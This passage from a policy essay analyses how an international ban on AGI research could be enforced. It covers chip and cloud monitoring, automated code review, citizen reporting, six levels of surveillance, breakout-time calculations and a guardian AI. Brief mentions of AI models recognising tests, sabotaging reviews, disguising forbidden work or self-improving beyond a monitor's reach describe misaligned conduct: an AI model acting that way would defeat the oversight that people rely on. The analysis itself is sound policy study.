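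Scher judges a cluster of eight H100s "effectively undetectable", meaning that he knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters in the world, though he says he has not analysed the question in detail. An enforcer could still find some through a tip or a suspicious purchase, but it would probably fall far short of the nearly 99 per cent interception rate in the earlier example with 30,000 capable people.

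Scher thinks the hardest problem is a data centre that the authorities don't know about. Its owners could test research ideas there and run AI models that generate new ones and write code for experiments. Scher mainly has secret state facilities in mind, but a single server in a spare room poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because nobody can monitor what a chip is doing without knowing where it is.

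### Rented computers, publications and finished models

A team without its own chips could rent them from a cloud company, which would have a record of the payment and some information about the work. Two of the eight enforcement proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require cloud companies to check who their customers are. Automated systems could also examine how much power and memory bandwidth a job uses. Cloud companies already offer similar tools to detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining.

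Monitoring power use works best if the ban forbids a whole kind of activity, such as training any new model. Scher expects realistic rules to be more complicated. A power reading doesn't show whether a method is forbidden or permitted, so the enforcer would need to see the code.

A small project that rents chips is most likely to be exposed when it tries to scale up. Ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a team with a promising method has a strong reason to test it on more chips. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and check that every method in it is either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. An unfamiliar training algorithm would suggest forbidden research elsewhere. Scher considers this check especially valuable. It would catch the inventor of a method like the transformer, whose main benefits appear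 at large scale, but would miss a method that produced AGI on the hardware its inventor already had.

Some violators would reveal themselves. People who oppose the ban on principle might publish their results or organise meetings, and an enforcer could find them by monitoring public sources, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does when it collects scientific papers to look for signs of undeclared nuclear work. A researcher who suddenly stops publishing might also attract attention, but this sign would be less useful under a ban on publishing such research, because thousands of people would stop at the same time.

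Inspectors could also test new AI models for improvements that known methods and compute don't explain. This would reveal a covert project only after it had released a model or let outsiders use one. A model's abilities are hard to predict, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so Scher thinks a surprising score would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove anything.

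### Automated review of code and AI use

Reading everyone's research code would take many inspectors, so Scher suggests that an AI do it. At each high-risk organisation, the AI would scan all code, experiment logs and research documents. If a file implemented a new training algorithm, for example, the AI could report only that fact to a human inspector, without showing them the file. Programmers already use similar tools to look for bugs and security holes.

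For AI code review to work inside a cooperating organisation, inspectors need proof that the review happens every time and covers the code people really run. The reviewing AI must also be good at the job, resist attempts to trick it, and not sabotage the work itself. Barnett and colleagues give automated auditors a low readiness grade, meaning that not even working prototypes exist.

Reviewing how people use commercial AI models would reach many more people, including small teams. Someone who asks a company's model to design experiments or write training code leaves a record with that company, and a classifier could scan each request and answer for forbidden research. Many AI companies already scan for other prohibited uses, so Scher expects adding AI research to the list to be fairly easy. Proving to outside inspectors that the scanning covers everything would be difficult. Users, or the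 models themselves, might also disguise the work as something permitted.

A long series of requests might show what a person was trying to build, so an investigator could learn more from records of them than from most physical traces. But the method covers only monitored chips, and Scher says it would give high confidence only if the enforcer monitored virtually all relevant chips. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without sending requests to a company. As open models become more capable, a covert team has less reason to use a commercial one.

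The same scan would also flag students and authorised researchers, whose requests may look much like a violator's. Scher would have human reviewers see only the cases that an automated system had flagged. This would protect most users' privacy, but people would still have to sort out the false alarms.

### A duty to report

The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the wartime atomic bomb project and later helped found the Pugwash movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, wanted the whole population to help with detection. In *Societal Verification* (1993), he observed that people generally accept inspections for other weapons that are 90 to 95 per cent effective. He thought abolishing nuclear weapons would require an error close to zero, which technology alone could not achieve.

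His remedy was to make reporting a violation both a right and a legal duty. The treaty would require each country to write this into its law, so that a citizen who told an international authority about a secret weapons programme would be obeying the law instead of committing treason. The idea goes back to the 1940s and 1950s. Among its early advocates, Lewis Bohn wanted to make it a crime to conceal a violation, and Leo Szilard proposed a tax-free reward of a million dollars for reporting one, paid by the accused government.

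Rotblat was wary of rewards because they might encourage false reports. He also worried about hoaxes, which a government or terrorist group could use to discredit the system. He therefore suggested ignoring anonymous reports, checking each informant's good faith, and perhaps punishing deliberate lies. Accepting anonymous tips, as Scher advises, would bring in more reports from frightened witnesses, but also more reports that nobody can check.

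Scientists would also act as watchdogs. Their organisations could keep a register of experts and note when someone changed jobs, stopped publishing, or recruited more young researchers than a project seemed to need. Rotblat believed they could do this without appearing to spy on their colleagues. A similar register for AI might reveal a company or university group quietly assembling a team, but it would provide little information about an individual who kept an ordinary job and worked on a forbidden project in the evenings.

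The main evidence that people would report a covert project is an opinion poll from 1958. In all six countries surveyed, a clear majority favoured a duty to report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons, and at least half of the respondents said they would report one themselves. Overall, 84 per cent of scientists and engineers said they would report, compared with 69 per cent of other respondents. If five people chosen at random each had a 69 per cent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one would do so would be 99.7 per cent. But nobody recruits a covert team at random, and what people tell a pollster about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what they would do to a friend. All six countries were democracies, and Rotblat thought that someone should repeat the survey.

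Governments have not tried the idea on any scale. During negotiations on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, supporters proposed a "Rotblat clause", but the negotiators did not adopt it. According to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, a community of academics and campaign groups has grown up instead, studying satellite images and other public information for signs of nuclear activity. Most of them work in the United States and Western Europe, and they tend to look at countries that Western governments already distrust. Their work shows that outsiders can monitor large facilities, which are also the easy case for AI.

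Rotblat expected citizen reporting to be effective because a nuclear weapons programme needs many specialists and complex facilities, so many people could notice it. Hardly anyone would be in a position to notice a small AI project. He also relied on the public's fear of nuclear war to motivate reporting. People who feared superintelligence as much might be just as willing to report, but few neighbours could recognise a forbidden training run. A general duty to report would therefore probably produce many tips about harmless hobbyists.

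### Two small groups

In 1964, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a few people could design a nuclear bomb from public information. It gave the task to young physicists with recent doctorates but no weapons experience or access to secrets. When they needed the result of an explosive test, they described the test, and the laboratory's experts told them what would have happened. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a plutonium design that the laboratory considered credible.

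Anyone watching the physicists design the bomb would have seen them reading library books and doing calculations. They didn't build it, which would have required the plutonium and real explosive tests that inspectors look for. A covert AI team could be just as inconspicuous while working out its method. It would then need chips, just as the physicists would have needed plutonium, unless a home computer were enough.

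Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, was much larger and easier to notice. It had about 10,000 members in Japan, bought chemicals through front companies, and built a plant near Mount Fuji to make the nerve agent sarin. In the summer of 1993, members sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a Tokyo building. The bacteria were a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Neighbours complained about the smell and officials took a sample, but laboratories identified the bacteria only years later.

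In June 1994, the sect released sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people. The police first suspected a local man who kept chemicals at home. Soon afterwards, people living near the plant complained of fumes, and that autumn police chemists found traces of a sarin by-product in the soil there. A national newspaper reported the finding on 1 January 1995. The police were preparing to raid the sect when, on 20 March, its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

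Neighbours noticed something wrong both times, as Rotblat would have hoped, and chemists had strong evidence about four months before the subway attack. The authorities were slow to connect the clues and to act, partly because Japanese law gave religious organisations strong protection against official interference. An enforcer with good sensors could fail in the same way.

A small AI team could fail many times without giving the kind of warning that Aum Shinrikyo did. The sect's sarin production released fumes and contaminated the soil, and its earlier attacks gave the police nearly two years to find it. A failed training run normally harms nobody and doesn't disturb the neighbours.

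## How intrusive would monitoring have to become as hardware needs fall?

A small AI project leaves few traces outside the room where it happens. To catch more of these projects, an enforcer has to look further into people's work, then their computers, and finally their homes. The table divides monitoring into six levels.

| Level of monitoring | What the enforcer can see | What escapes | What makes it insufficient |
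|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chip makers and large data centres | New AI chips, and sites that use thousands of them | Small clusters, chips sold earlier, gaming cards | A dangerous system needs only a few dozen chips |
| 2. Declared AI organisations | Code, experiments and plans inside known laboratories | Undeclared groups, former staff | Outsiders acquire the skills and the chips |
| 3. Named researchers | Their jobs, their answers in interviews, their work devices | Private work at home, people on no list | Skills spread widely, or AI agents replace experts |
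| 4. Services that everyone uses | Rented computing, hosted code, requests to AI assistants | Work on the builder's own machine | Capable models run on privately owned hardware |
| 5. All personal computers | The programs people run | Old, altered or smuggled machines | Owners learn to defeat the controls |
| 6. Continuous observation of people | Speech, screens, hand movements, surroundings | Thoughts, and anything the watchers misread | No further level remains |

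An enforcer who added a level of monitoring would usually keep the earlier ones, since a project too small for satellites to find may still have to buy chips.

### Chips, companies and researchers

Monitoring chip makers and large data centres barely intrudes on private life. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who discuss the same controls in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimate in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate this supply chain.

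A large hidden data centre would also be hard to power. By one rough calculation, 10,000 leading chips running on diesel generators inside a mountain would need about one tanker truck of fuel a day. Yudkowsky and Soares think governments could find every relevant site as long as training a leading system takes more than 100,000 chips, but that assurance would no longer hold long before the requirement fell to sixteen chips.

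Inspectors can examine the research itself inside declared organisations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests similar auditors for high-risk AI organisations. A cheaper measure would have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was under way, though Scher expects this to fail against a highly competent violator. He also suggests that organisations and researchers register their plans in advance, which would work much like a licence. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also make it harder for someone who skipped it to claim a misunderstanding.

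Monitoring named researchers goes further, because it follows people as well as institutions. Scher would require monitoring software on the work devices of high-risk researchers. Many employers already use such software, though giving outside inspectors access to the results would be new. A researcher could avoid it by switching to a personal laptop. To counter this, Scher proposes making high-risk researchers work in secured rooms without personal devices, and checking network activity and door-entry records, as companies do when they suspect that an employee has a secret second job. These measures would not show what researchers did at home in the evening.

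Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. In 1994, the United States and other countries set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for such incentives and for monitoring researchers' employment. In a footnote, they also suggest that governments might explore treating a researcher's deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

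### Shared services, home computers and private life

Monitoring cloud rental, code hosting and AI assistants would affect all their users, most of whom have nothing to do with AI research. A code-hosting site could search its files for forbidden training methods, for example. Computer scientists often develop their code in public, and Scher notes that this practice would have to change for high-risk work.

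He also observes that intensively monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensively monitoring people. This distinction matters less when the AI is somebody's assistant, because a year of requests can reveal a person's health, finances and political opinions along with their research. An automated scanner might report only forbidden research, but it would still have to read the other requests.

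Another option is to make assistants bad at AI research, which would reduce the need to read people's requests. Scher gives the example of a rule that would cap code at 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set threshold on tests of AI research skill. But nobody can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, and programmers would lose a useful tool.

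If a home computer could train a dangerous system, or run one that did forbidden research, monitoring shared services would miss the most dangerous projects. Scher and colleagues object to monitoring consumer computers on practical and moral grounds. Their objections are a strong reason to ask whether a computer could enforce the ban without reporting on its owner.

One option is a hardware lock that blocks any program without an approved digital signature. Many phones and game consoles already work this way. The lock would not need to send anyone a record of what the owner did, so it could protect privacy much better than software that inspected every file.

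A universal lock would still take away a great deal of freedom. Someone who can write and run any program can write one that trains an AI, so the lock would have to forbid homemade programs or limit the calculations that training relies on. People who dislike the restrictions on a phone can buy an ordinary computer instead, but the lock would remove that choice. Scher considers a related measure, in which AI chips would run only approved models. He warns that its closest precedent, the digital locks on films, music and software, has a poor track record. Unlocked computers would also remain in use for years after the rule took effect.

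Continuous observation of people would avoid these technical problems, because a camera like those in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon can record a screen whether or not the computer is locked. It would still miss ideas that people worked out in their heads, so if a new method came mostly from theory, the enforcer might see nothing suspicious until someone began to write it down.

### Where current law stands

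Current AI laws mostly regulate developers. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers whose models pose a "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Smaller developers who put a general-purpose model on the market have lighter duties, but the act exempts models built and used solely for scientific research. California's frontier AI law of 2025 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

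Eight H100s would take a hundred years to reach the European threshold and a thousand to reach the Californian one. Neither law bans AGI or requires individual researchers to obtain a licence. Both laws fall under declared organisations on the six-level scale, and their requirements are much milder than resident inspectors or compulsory code review.

Some older American laws do reach individuals. Scher and colleagues give three examples:

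- Under export controls, someone in the United States may need a licence before sharing controlled technology with a foreign person, even if nothing leaves the country.
- Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid an inventor to publish or even use an invention that affects national security.
- Until 1996, the government treated cryptography as a military article, and used export rules to hold back its wider development and use.

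These laws mostly control what people may share, and the government can enforce them without watching anyone's daily work. Their reach is also legally uncertain. American law treats nuclear weapon design information as secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, creates it. In 1979, the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated freedom of speech.

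The proposals for an AI ban go well beyond these laws. The draft treaty, Turchin's AI Police and Scher's later paper all include monitoring of individual researchers.

### Two wordings of the mandate

A legislator could word the blocking mandate as "no rival, ever" or as "keep the risk below a stated level for a stated time". The choice affects how much monitoring the enforcer needs, even if the technology is the same.

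Under the first wording, a small annual risk adds up to a large one over a long enough period. In the earlier example, the enforcer kept the risk to 1 per cent over thirty years, or about 0.034 per cent a year. At that rate, the ban would be more likely than not to fail within about 2,100 years.

The enforcer could do better by steadily reducing the yearly risk. If that risk halved every decade, the chance of ever failing would be only about 0.7 per cent. But falling hardware needs raise the risk, so the enforcer would have to intensify its monitoring just to keep the risk constant, and intensify it further to lower the risk.

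For the second wording, suppose the mandate allows a 10 per cent risk over ten years. The table uses the earlier interception formula and the same assumptions about how many people try and how often they succeed. The monitoring level beside each rate is a rough judgement, because nobody has measured what share of covert projects each level would catch.

| Capable people | What a covert project needs | Interception rate for a 10 per cent risk over ten years | Levels for that mandate | Levels for "no rival, ever" |
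|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Many chips and rare skills | None | 1, to keep the number this low | 1 to 3 |
| 30,000 | A small cluster and expert knowledge | 65% | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| 1 million | A few chips and a capable AI assistant | 98.9% | 1 to 4, perhaps 5 | 1 to 6 |
| 30 million | A home computer and a published method | 99.96% | 1 to 6 | 1 to 6, without a guarantee |

With 30,000 capable people, the weaker mandate lets the enforcer miss about a third of all attempts, so interviews, informants and controls on chips might be enough. With 30 million, the enforcer has to stop nearly every attempt even under the weaker mandate. But the weaker mandate expires after ten years, and a government could then decide that the next stage of monitoring would be worse than the remaining risk. A permanent mandate has no point at which the government would make that decision.

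The draft treaty has elements of both wordings. Scher and colleagues allow no breakout to superintelligence, but they intend the ban to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They also foresee that world leaders might have to weigh the risk of a covert project under the ban against the risk of ending the ban and building superintelligence themselves. That comparison could set the stated level of risk. A government would keep the ban as long as a covert success seemed less dangerous than open development, and would not need to reduce the risk to zero.

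Yudkowsky and Soares also accept an imperfect ban. They acknowledge that some people would continue forbidden research, but expect them to progress more slowly without funding or law-abiding colleagues. An enforcer aiming to slow such research could miss some lone researchers and still consider the ban useful.

### Does an indefinite ban lead to a police state?

In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that an indefinite pause on AI would probably fail in the long run without "a worldwide police state". *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* quotes this prediction to dispute it.

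Barnett argued from the incentives of states. Governments would like to tax capital at a high minimum rate, but tax havens persist because each country gains by undercutting the others. A country that developed advanced AI while the rest abstained could gain far more, perhaps becoming richer than all the others combined. He concluded that a long pause would probably need a world government, and that creating one might require war against countries that refused to join.

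He then argued that this government would have to keep tightening its control over people. Based on an estimate of the human brain's computation, he suggested that training a human-level AI should eventually be possible with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The price of computing had halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban on computer hardware made it eleven times as expensive, continued progress at that pace could cancel the increase in about a decade. Better algorithms would lower the requirement faster still. Small groups can discover such algorithms and publish them online, so preventing this would require a police force that suppressed what people ordinarily regard as free speech.

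Barnett called his conclusion uncertain. He did not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state, and he agreed that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe. He objected that the evidence for such a catastrophe was too weak to justify the risk.

The argument about states depends on what governments believe they would gain from a secret project. Yudkowsky and Soares expect far fewer such projects if leaders understand that a superintelligence would kill them and their families. A tax haven profits from refusing to follow other countries' rules, but a government that believed a superintelligence would be fatal would see nothing to gain from building one. Governments would still be tempted if their leaders thought they could stop at a useful AGI, or that their own scientists would succeed in controlling a superintelligence.

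The hardware argument depends on a new method as well as cheaper chips. Training DeepSeek-V3 took three times as much compute as Barnett's brain-based figure of 10²⁴ FLOP, and the model is not an AGI. Someone must still discover how to use 10²⁴ FLOP as well as the brain does, and a research ban might delay that discovery for a long time. If the ban failed to do so, Barnett's conclusion would be much harder to reject, because sixteen H100s can already perform that much computation in five years.

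*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* replies that forecasts like Barnett's probably repeat an old mistake. In its comparison, economic growth and innovation continued in other industries. This is a reason to doubt that stopping AGI would bring general stagnation, or that people must choose between AGI and ruin. It is a weaker answer to Barnett's point about enforcement, because an economy can grow while the police monitor researchers.

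### Stopping the fall in hardware needs

Barnett assumes that chips and algorithms keep improving under the ban. A government could instead try to stop both from improving, so that nobody could ever build a dangerous system on a home computer and home computers would not need monitoring.

Stopping progress in chips would require very little surveillance of people. Scher and colleagues would consider extending the draft treaty's restrictions on chip design to research on consumer hardware that could train AI efficiently. An enforcer could inspect the chip factories and work with the three main suppliers of chip-design software to keep their tools out of forbidden projects. Without new designs, hardware prices would probably fall much more slowly.

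Algorithms are harder to control than hardware. Supporters of this approach expect that stopping large-scale commercial investment would stop most algorithmic progress, because companies pay most of the researchers and provide the chips for large experiments. They compare policing the remaining research to policing nuclear weapons research. Physicists can freely study new kinds of laser, and the authorities intervene only when someone tries to use one to enrich uranium. Computer scientists could likewise keep working on most subjects, and officials would intervene when someone tried to publish a much more efficient way of training a general-purpose model.

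The comparison with nuclear weapons may be too optimistic. Few people want to design better ones in their spare time, while AI research attracts many hobbyists and offers large rewards. Public disapproval could reduce the number of people who pursue it, and supporters of the ban rely heavily on this, but it would do little to deter someone who considered the ban a mistake.

The ban would also have to stop individual discoveries, because a single one could greatly reduce the compute needed. If a new method saved as much compute as the transformer did by one estimate, sixteen H100s could train the equivalent of a 10²⁴ FLOP model in about eight months instead of five years. Once someone had published the method, no enforcer could undo its spread. Scher points out that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge.

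Halting progress would spare the general public but require closer monitoring of researchers. The enforcer would have to review publications, track who was working on related subjects, and perhaps scan shared code. If the ban worked, this would affect tens of thousands of people instead of billions. If a powerful method leaked, the enforcer would still have to decide whether to monitor home computers, even after years of monitoring researchers.

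### Making the ban temporary

In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, another page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say it can't and shouldn't. They think that with enough time, researchers would probably find much more efficient ways to create AI, or someone would evade the ban. They guess that keeping humanity at its present level of technology forever would require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". Even without such control, they would consider permanent stagnation a poor choice, because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish to be.

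Yudkowsky and Soares plan to use the delay to make people smarter. They think today's scientists rely too much on trial and error for a problem that humanity must solve on its first attempt. They hope that biotechnology could produce researchers with greatly enhanced intelligence within decades, and that these researchers might be able to create a superintelligence safely.

Producing enhanced researchers may take longer than hardware limits would remain effective. If enhancement began with embryos, the first enhanced people would need about 25 years to grow up and train as researchers, even if the technology were ready today. By the earlier estimates, the gap between the draft treaty's two training thresholds would close in about four years at the historical rate of algorithmic progress, or in 42 years if progress slowed sharply. At the historical rate, the temporary ban would therefore depend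 on restricting research and monitoring researchers for most of its duration.

Safety research could shorten the time further. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that scientists who study how language models work would learn enough to build much more efficient AIs well before they learned enough to make them safe. An enforcer who accepted this would have to monitor these scientists too, even though they are trying to make the ban unnecessary, and might have to keep some of their results secret.

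A temporary ban may also be difficult to end. Barnett pointed to Germany, where a three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 became part of a permanent phase-out. He doubted that anyone could prove an advanced AI safe within decades, especially if it might hide its intentions. Chips might also accumulate during a pause, so lifting it could cause a sudden jump in capability that governments would be reluctant to allow.

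The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting their ban include a field of safety research with a record of success over several years and an established consensus that its methods work. These conditions are sensible but have no date attached, so a ban intended to be temporary could last long enough to need the higher levels of monitoring. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though it might also be too short. A fixed term of that length would make it easier to promise the public that home computers would remain private.

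Starting early would also help limit how intrusive monitoring has to become. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan assumes that AI development stops soon, and they expect later plans to be harder to carry out and to restrict personal freedom more. Each year of delay leaves more chips to find and more efficient methods in circulation when the ban begins.

### Limits based on breakout time

Breakout time is how long a violator needs to complete a forbidden project. Negotiators built the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran around this measure, aiming to keep the country at least a year from having enough material for a bomb. An AI ban could similarly adjust its limits on chips and models so that the enforcer always had time to find and stop a covert project.

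The time an enforcer needs depends on how often a project produces evidence. If evidence turns up at a constant average rate, as Gan assumes, catching 98.9 per cent of projects takes 4.5 times the average wait for evidence, since −ln(0.011) ≈ 4.5. If that wait is six months, the enforcer needs a breakout time of 27 months. For a careful lone researcher who produces evidence only once every five years on average, it needs more than 22 years.

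One H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed performs about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP a year. If training had to take at least 27 months, the largest cluster that anyone could safely keep undeclared would be

compute for a dangerous system / (1.25 × 10²² × 2.25).

| Compute for a dangerous system | Largest undeclared cluster |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,600 H100s |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 360 H100s |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 36 H100s |
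| 10²³ FLOP | 3 H100s |
| 10²² FLOP | About a third of one H100 |

By this measure, the draft treaty's limit of sixteen H100s is cautious if a dangerous system takes 10²⁴ FLOP, but much too loose if it takes 10²³. If it takes 10²², the limit would have to be low enough to cover the fastest gaming cards, and the enforcer would have to register or control ordinary people's computers.

The calculation leaves out the builder's research time, which would lengthen the breakout, and the time the enforcer needs to act on a finding, which would use up part of the breakout time. A builder who started from open weights might also need far less compute. Since nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, any real limit would need a large margin for error.

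A treaty body could adjust its limits in response to new discoveries. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets such a body change the training thresholds, and they mention lowering the chip limit from sixteen to eight if necessary. If someone leaked a better algorithm, the body could reduce both at once. It could also order companies to delete their most capable unpublished models, so that a thief or a rogue employee would have to start from a weaker one. Neither step would remove copies of models that people had already downloaded.

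By the same arithmetic, governments can choose between watching hardware and watching people. If closer monitoring of researchers produced a finding every month instead of every six months, the necessary breakout time would fall from 27 months to 4.5 months. The safe cluster size for a 10²² FLOP system would then rise from a third of an H100 to about two H100s, which would spare owners of gaming computers. But researchers would have much less privacy, and the extra monitoring would help only if it covered the people likely to break the ban.

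Governments could instead remove the hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. With that much warning, enforcers could rely far less on monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues decided against this option because they think monitoring can work and existing AI is worth keeping. Decommissioning would also gain that time only while a dangerous system needed specialised chips. If ordinary computers were enough, governments would have to remove those too, or return to monitoring the people who used them.

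## Could a guardian AI enforce the ban with less intrusion?

A legislator could also word the blocking mandate as "stop any rival before it can do harm". The enforcer could then leave a forbidden project alone until its system was close to becoming dangerous. Human police would find that moment hard to judge, and few would dare to wait for it. A guardian AI far ahead of every rival might be able to judge the moment and wait, because it could understand a project better than the builder did.

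In the earlier example with 30,000 capable people, the enforcer had to shut down 89 of the 90 projects started over thirty years, although only about one of them would have succeeded. A guardian that could recognise a dangerous project in time would act about once. With 30 million capable people, it would act about 900 times instead of 90,000.

Most builders would then never hear from the guardian. But it would still have to observe them, since it can't otherwise tell that a project is harmless. How closely it must watch depends on how quickly a harmless project can become dangerous.

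### Is there time to wait?

Tolerating a small project is safe only if

time to detect + time to respond < time from the first visible sign to danger.

The time to detect runs from the first sign the guardian could notice until it notices the problem. The time to respond covers confirming the finding, getting any necessary approval and shutting down the machine. Self-improvement could make the time to danger very short, because an AI that can do AI research may find ways to improve itself, and each improvement may help it find the next.

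Suppose a system on a small cluster shows the first visible sign when it starts doing useful research on its own, and becomes dangerous at about a thousand times that ability, or after ten doublings. Suppose also that a response takes 14 days and that evidence turns up at a constant average rate, as in Gan's model of two countries.

| | Slow self-improvement | Fast self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
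| Time per doubling | 3 months | 2 days |
| First visible sign to danger | 30 months | 20 days |
| Time left for detection | 29.5 months | 6 days |
| Longest average wait for evidence, to catch 98.9% | 6.6 months | 32 hours |
| Longest average wait for evidence, to catch 99.999% | 2.6 months | Half a day |

In the slow case, the guardian might manage with sales records, informants and occasional inspections. In the fast case, it would need new evidence about any possible project every day or so. That would probably require software on every suitable computer or cameras in the room, the two most intrusive of the six levels of monitoring.

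Even in the slow case, if a careful lone researcher produced evidence once every five years on average, the guardian would catch only 39 per cent of such projects in time. It would catch more if a growing system revealed itself, for example by trying to obtain money or more chips.

Self-improvement could also start slowly and then speed up. While a person still does half of the research, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall pace. If the person's share falls to 1 per cent, the limit rises to a hundredfold. Suppose the system's ability first doubles in three months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. All ten doublings then take just under six months, and the last five take less than six days. A guardian that needs 14 days to respond would have to act when the system had only about an eightieth of the dangerous ability. Waiting for clear danger would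 fail, even though the project would have looked slow for months.

Nobody knows which case a small actor's system would resemble. Eight H100s allow few experiments, so if experiments limit progress, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, self-improvement on that hardware might be very slow. Byrnes's brain-like method would be closer to the fast case, because its training run of perhaps two weeks would finish before the guardian in the example responded. The system might also spread to other machines. In 2003, the Slammer computer worm infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes.

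If the guardian could automatically cut a machine's power within an hour, it would have nearly the full 20 days for detection in the fast case, and an average wait of 4.4 days before detection would be enough to catch 98.9 per cent. But the power would go off before anyone had checked the finding.

Goertzel considered whether his AI Nanny could recognise a technology smarter than itself. He compared the nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison works while the rivals are people, or AIs not much better than people. But the nanny is inhibited from rapidly changing its own intelligence, and a rival would not be. The nanny's lead would shrink as a fast rival improved, so it could not safely wait to act until the two were evenly matched.

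### Does it matter if only a machine is watching?

A guardian might read everyone's files, keep only what is relevant and show the contents to no one. The American judge Richard Posner defended a less advanced version of this idea in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (Posner, 2005), a newspaper article about counterterrorism. He wrote that machine collection and processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy". Computers would first search the data for names, addresses and phone numbers that might have intelligence value. He argued that this sifting protects privacy, because a computer is not sentient and people never read most of the data.

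A critic on the privacy blog TeachPrivacy found the argument "quite startling and troublesome" because the programme would cover nearly everything Americans say or do, whether or not anyone suspected them of wrongdoing. A post on the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker separates two objections to government scanning of phone records. The first is that storing data creates a risk of misuse that would not otherwise exist. The second is to people looking at the records, which may happen after an algorithm flags them.

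A guardian that discarded irrelevant data would largely meet the objection about storage. How well it met the objection about human access would depend on how many innocent people it flagged. Even the very accurate test in the earlier screening example flagged 30,000 innocent people out of 30 million.

Posner's own reason also doesn't apply well to a guardian. The software he described matched names and numbers, whereas a guardian with general intelligence could work out from someone's messages that they were ill, in debt or having an affair, and could act on what it learned. Whether such a machine would be sentient is an open question, but a person might reasonably care more about what it could understand and do.

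Philosophers disagree about what privacy is, and the answer affects how intrusive a guardian AI would be. On the control account, people lose privacy when they lose control over who can access their information, whereas on the access account they lose it only when someone actually accesses it. If a neighbour receives your letter by mistake and returns it unopened, you have lost control of the letter but nobody has read it. *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (Macnish, 2018) applies the distinction to the mass collection of internet data that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The control account implies a significant invasion of privacy, while the access account implies a much smaller one. Macnish thinks the control account is mistaken, though he criticises government surveillance on other grounds.

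On the access account, a guardian AI is less intrusive only if reading by a machine doesn't count as access. That is plausible for a filter that matches phone numbers, but much less so for a guardian that understands the letter as well as the neighbour would have.

Automation can also make monitoring fairer, or hide its unfairness. Macnish's earlier paper, *Unblinking Eyes* (Macnish, 2012), compares human and automated monitoring of security cameras. In Glasgow in 2007, eight operators were responsible for 420 monitors, too many to watch at once, so they had to choose what to watch. In a British study from the mid-1990s, 65 per cent of the people whom operators watched for "no obvious reason" were teenagers, who made up less than 15 per cent of the population. Boredom isn't a problem for software, but its designers can unintentionally build their prejudices into it. Macnish therefore prefers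 software that alerts a human operator, with as much automation as possible so long as the system still works.

Human review of a guardian's decisions would catch some mistakes before they harmed anyone. It would also slow the response and let officials see the private files of the innocent people the guardian flagged. A few days' review would make little difference if a covert AGI improved itself slowly, but if it improved itself quickly, the guardian might have to choose between acting without review and acting too late.

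People may also change their behaviour just because something is watching them. *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?* (Leong, 2020), a forum post about weapons that small groups might one day obtain, describes a system that would look only for threats above a certain size. Leong suggests that, with advanced enough technology, people might have no access to the information unless the system found such a threat.

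A commenter replied that governments would soon want to use the system against ordinary terrorism. She also expected that people would distrust its privacy guarantees, however strong, and become less willing to take risks or do anything society stigmatises. Leong agreed that such a system would be terrifying, but worried that its absence might be worse once one person could kill thousands or millions. Neither offered data on how people behave when they believe only a machine is watching. The commenter's worry about distrust applies whether privacy means control or access, because people who wrongly believe officials can read their files will still censor themselves.

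### Structured transparency

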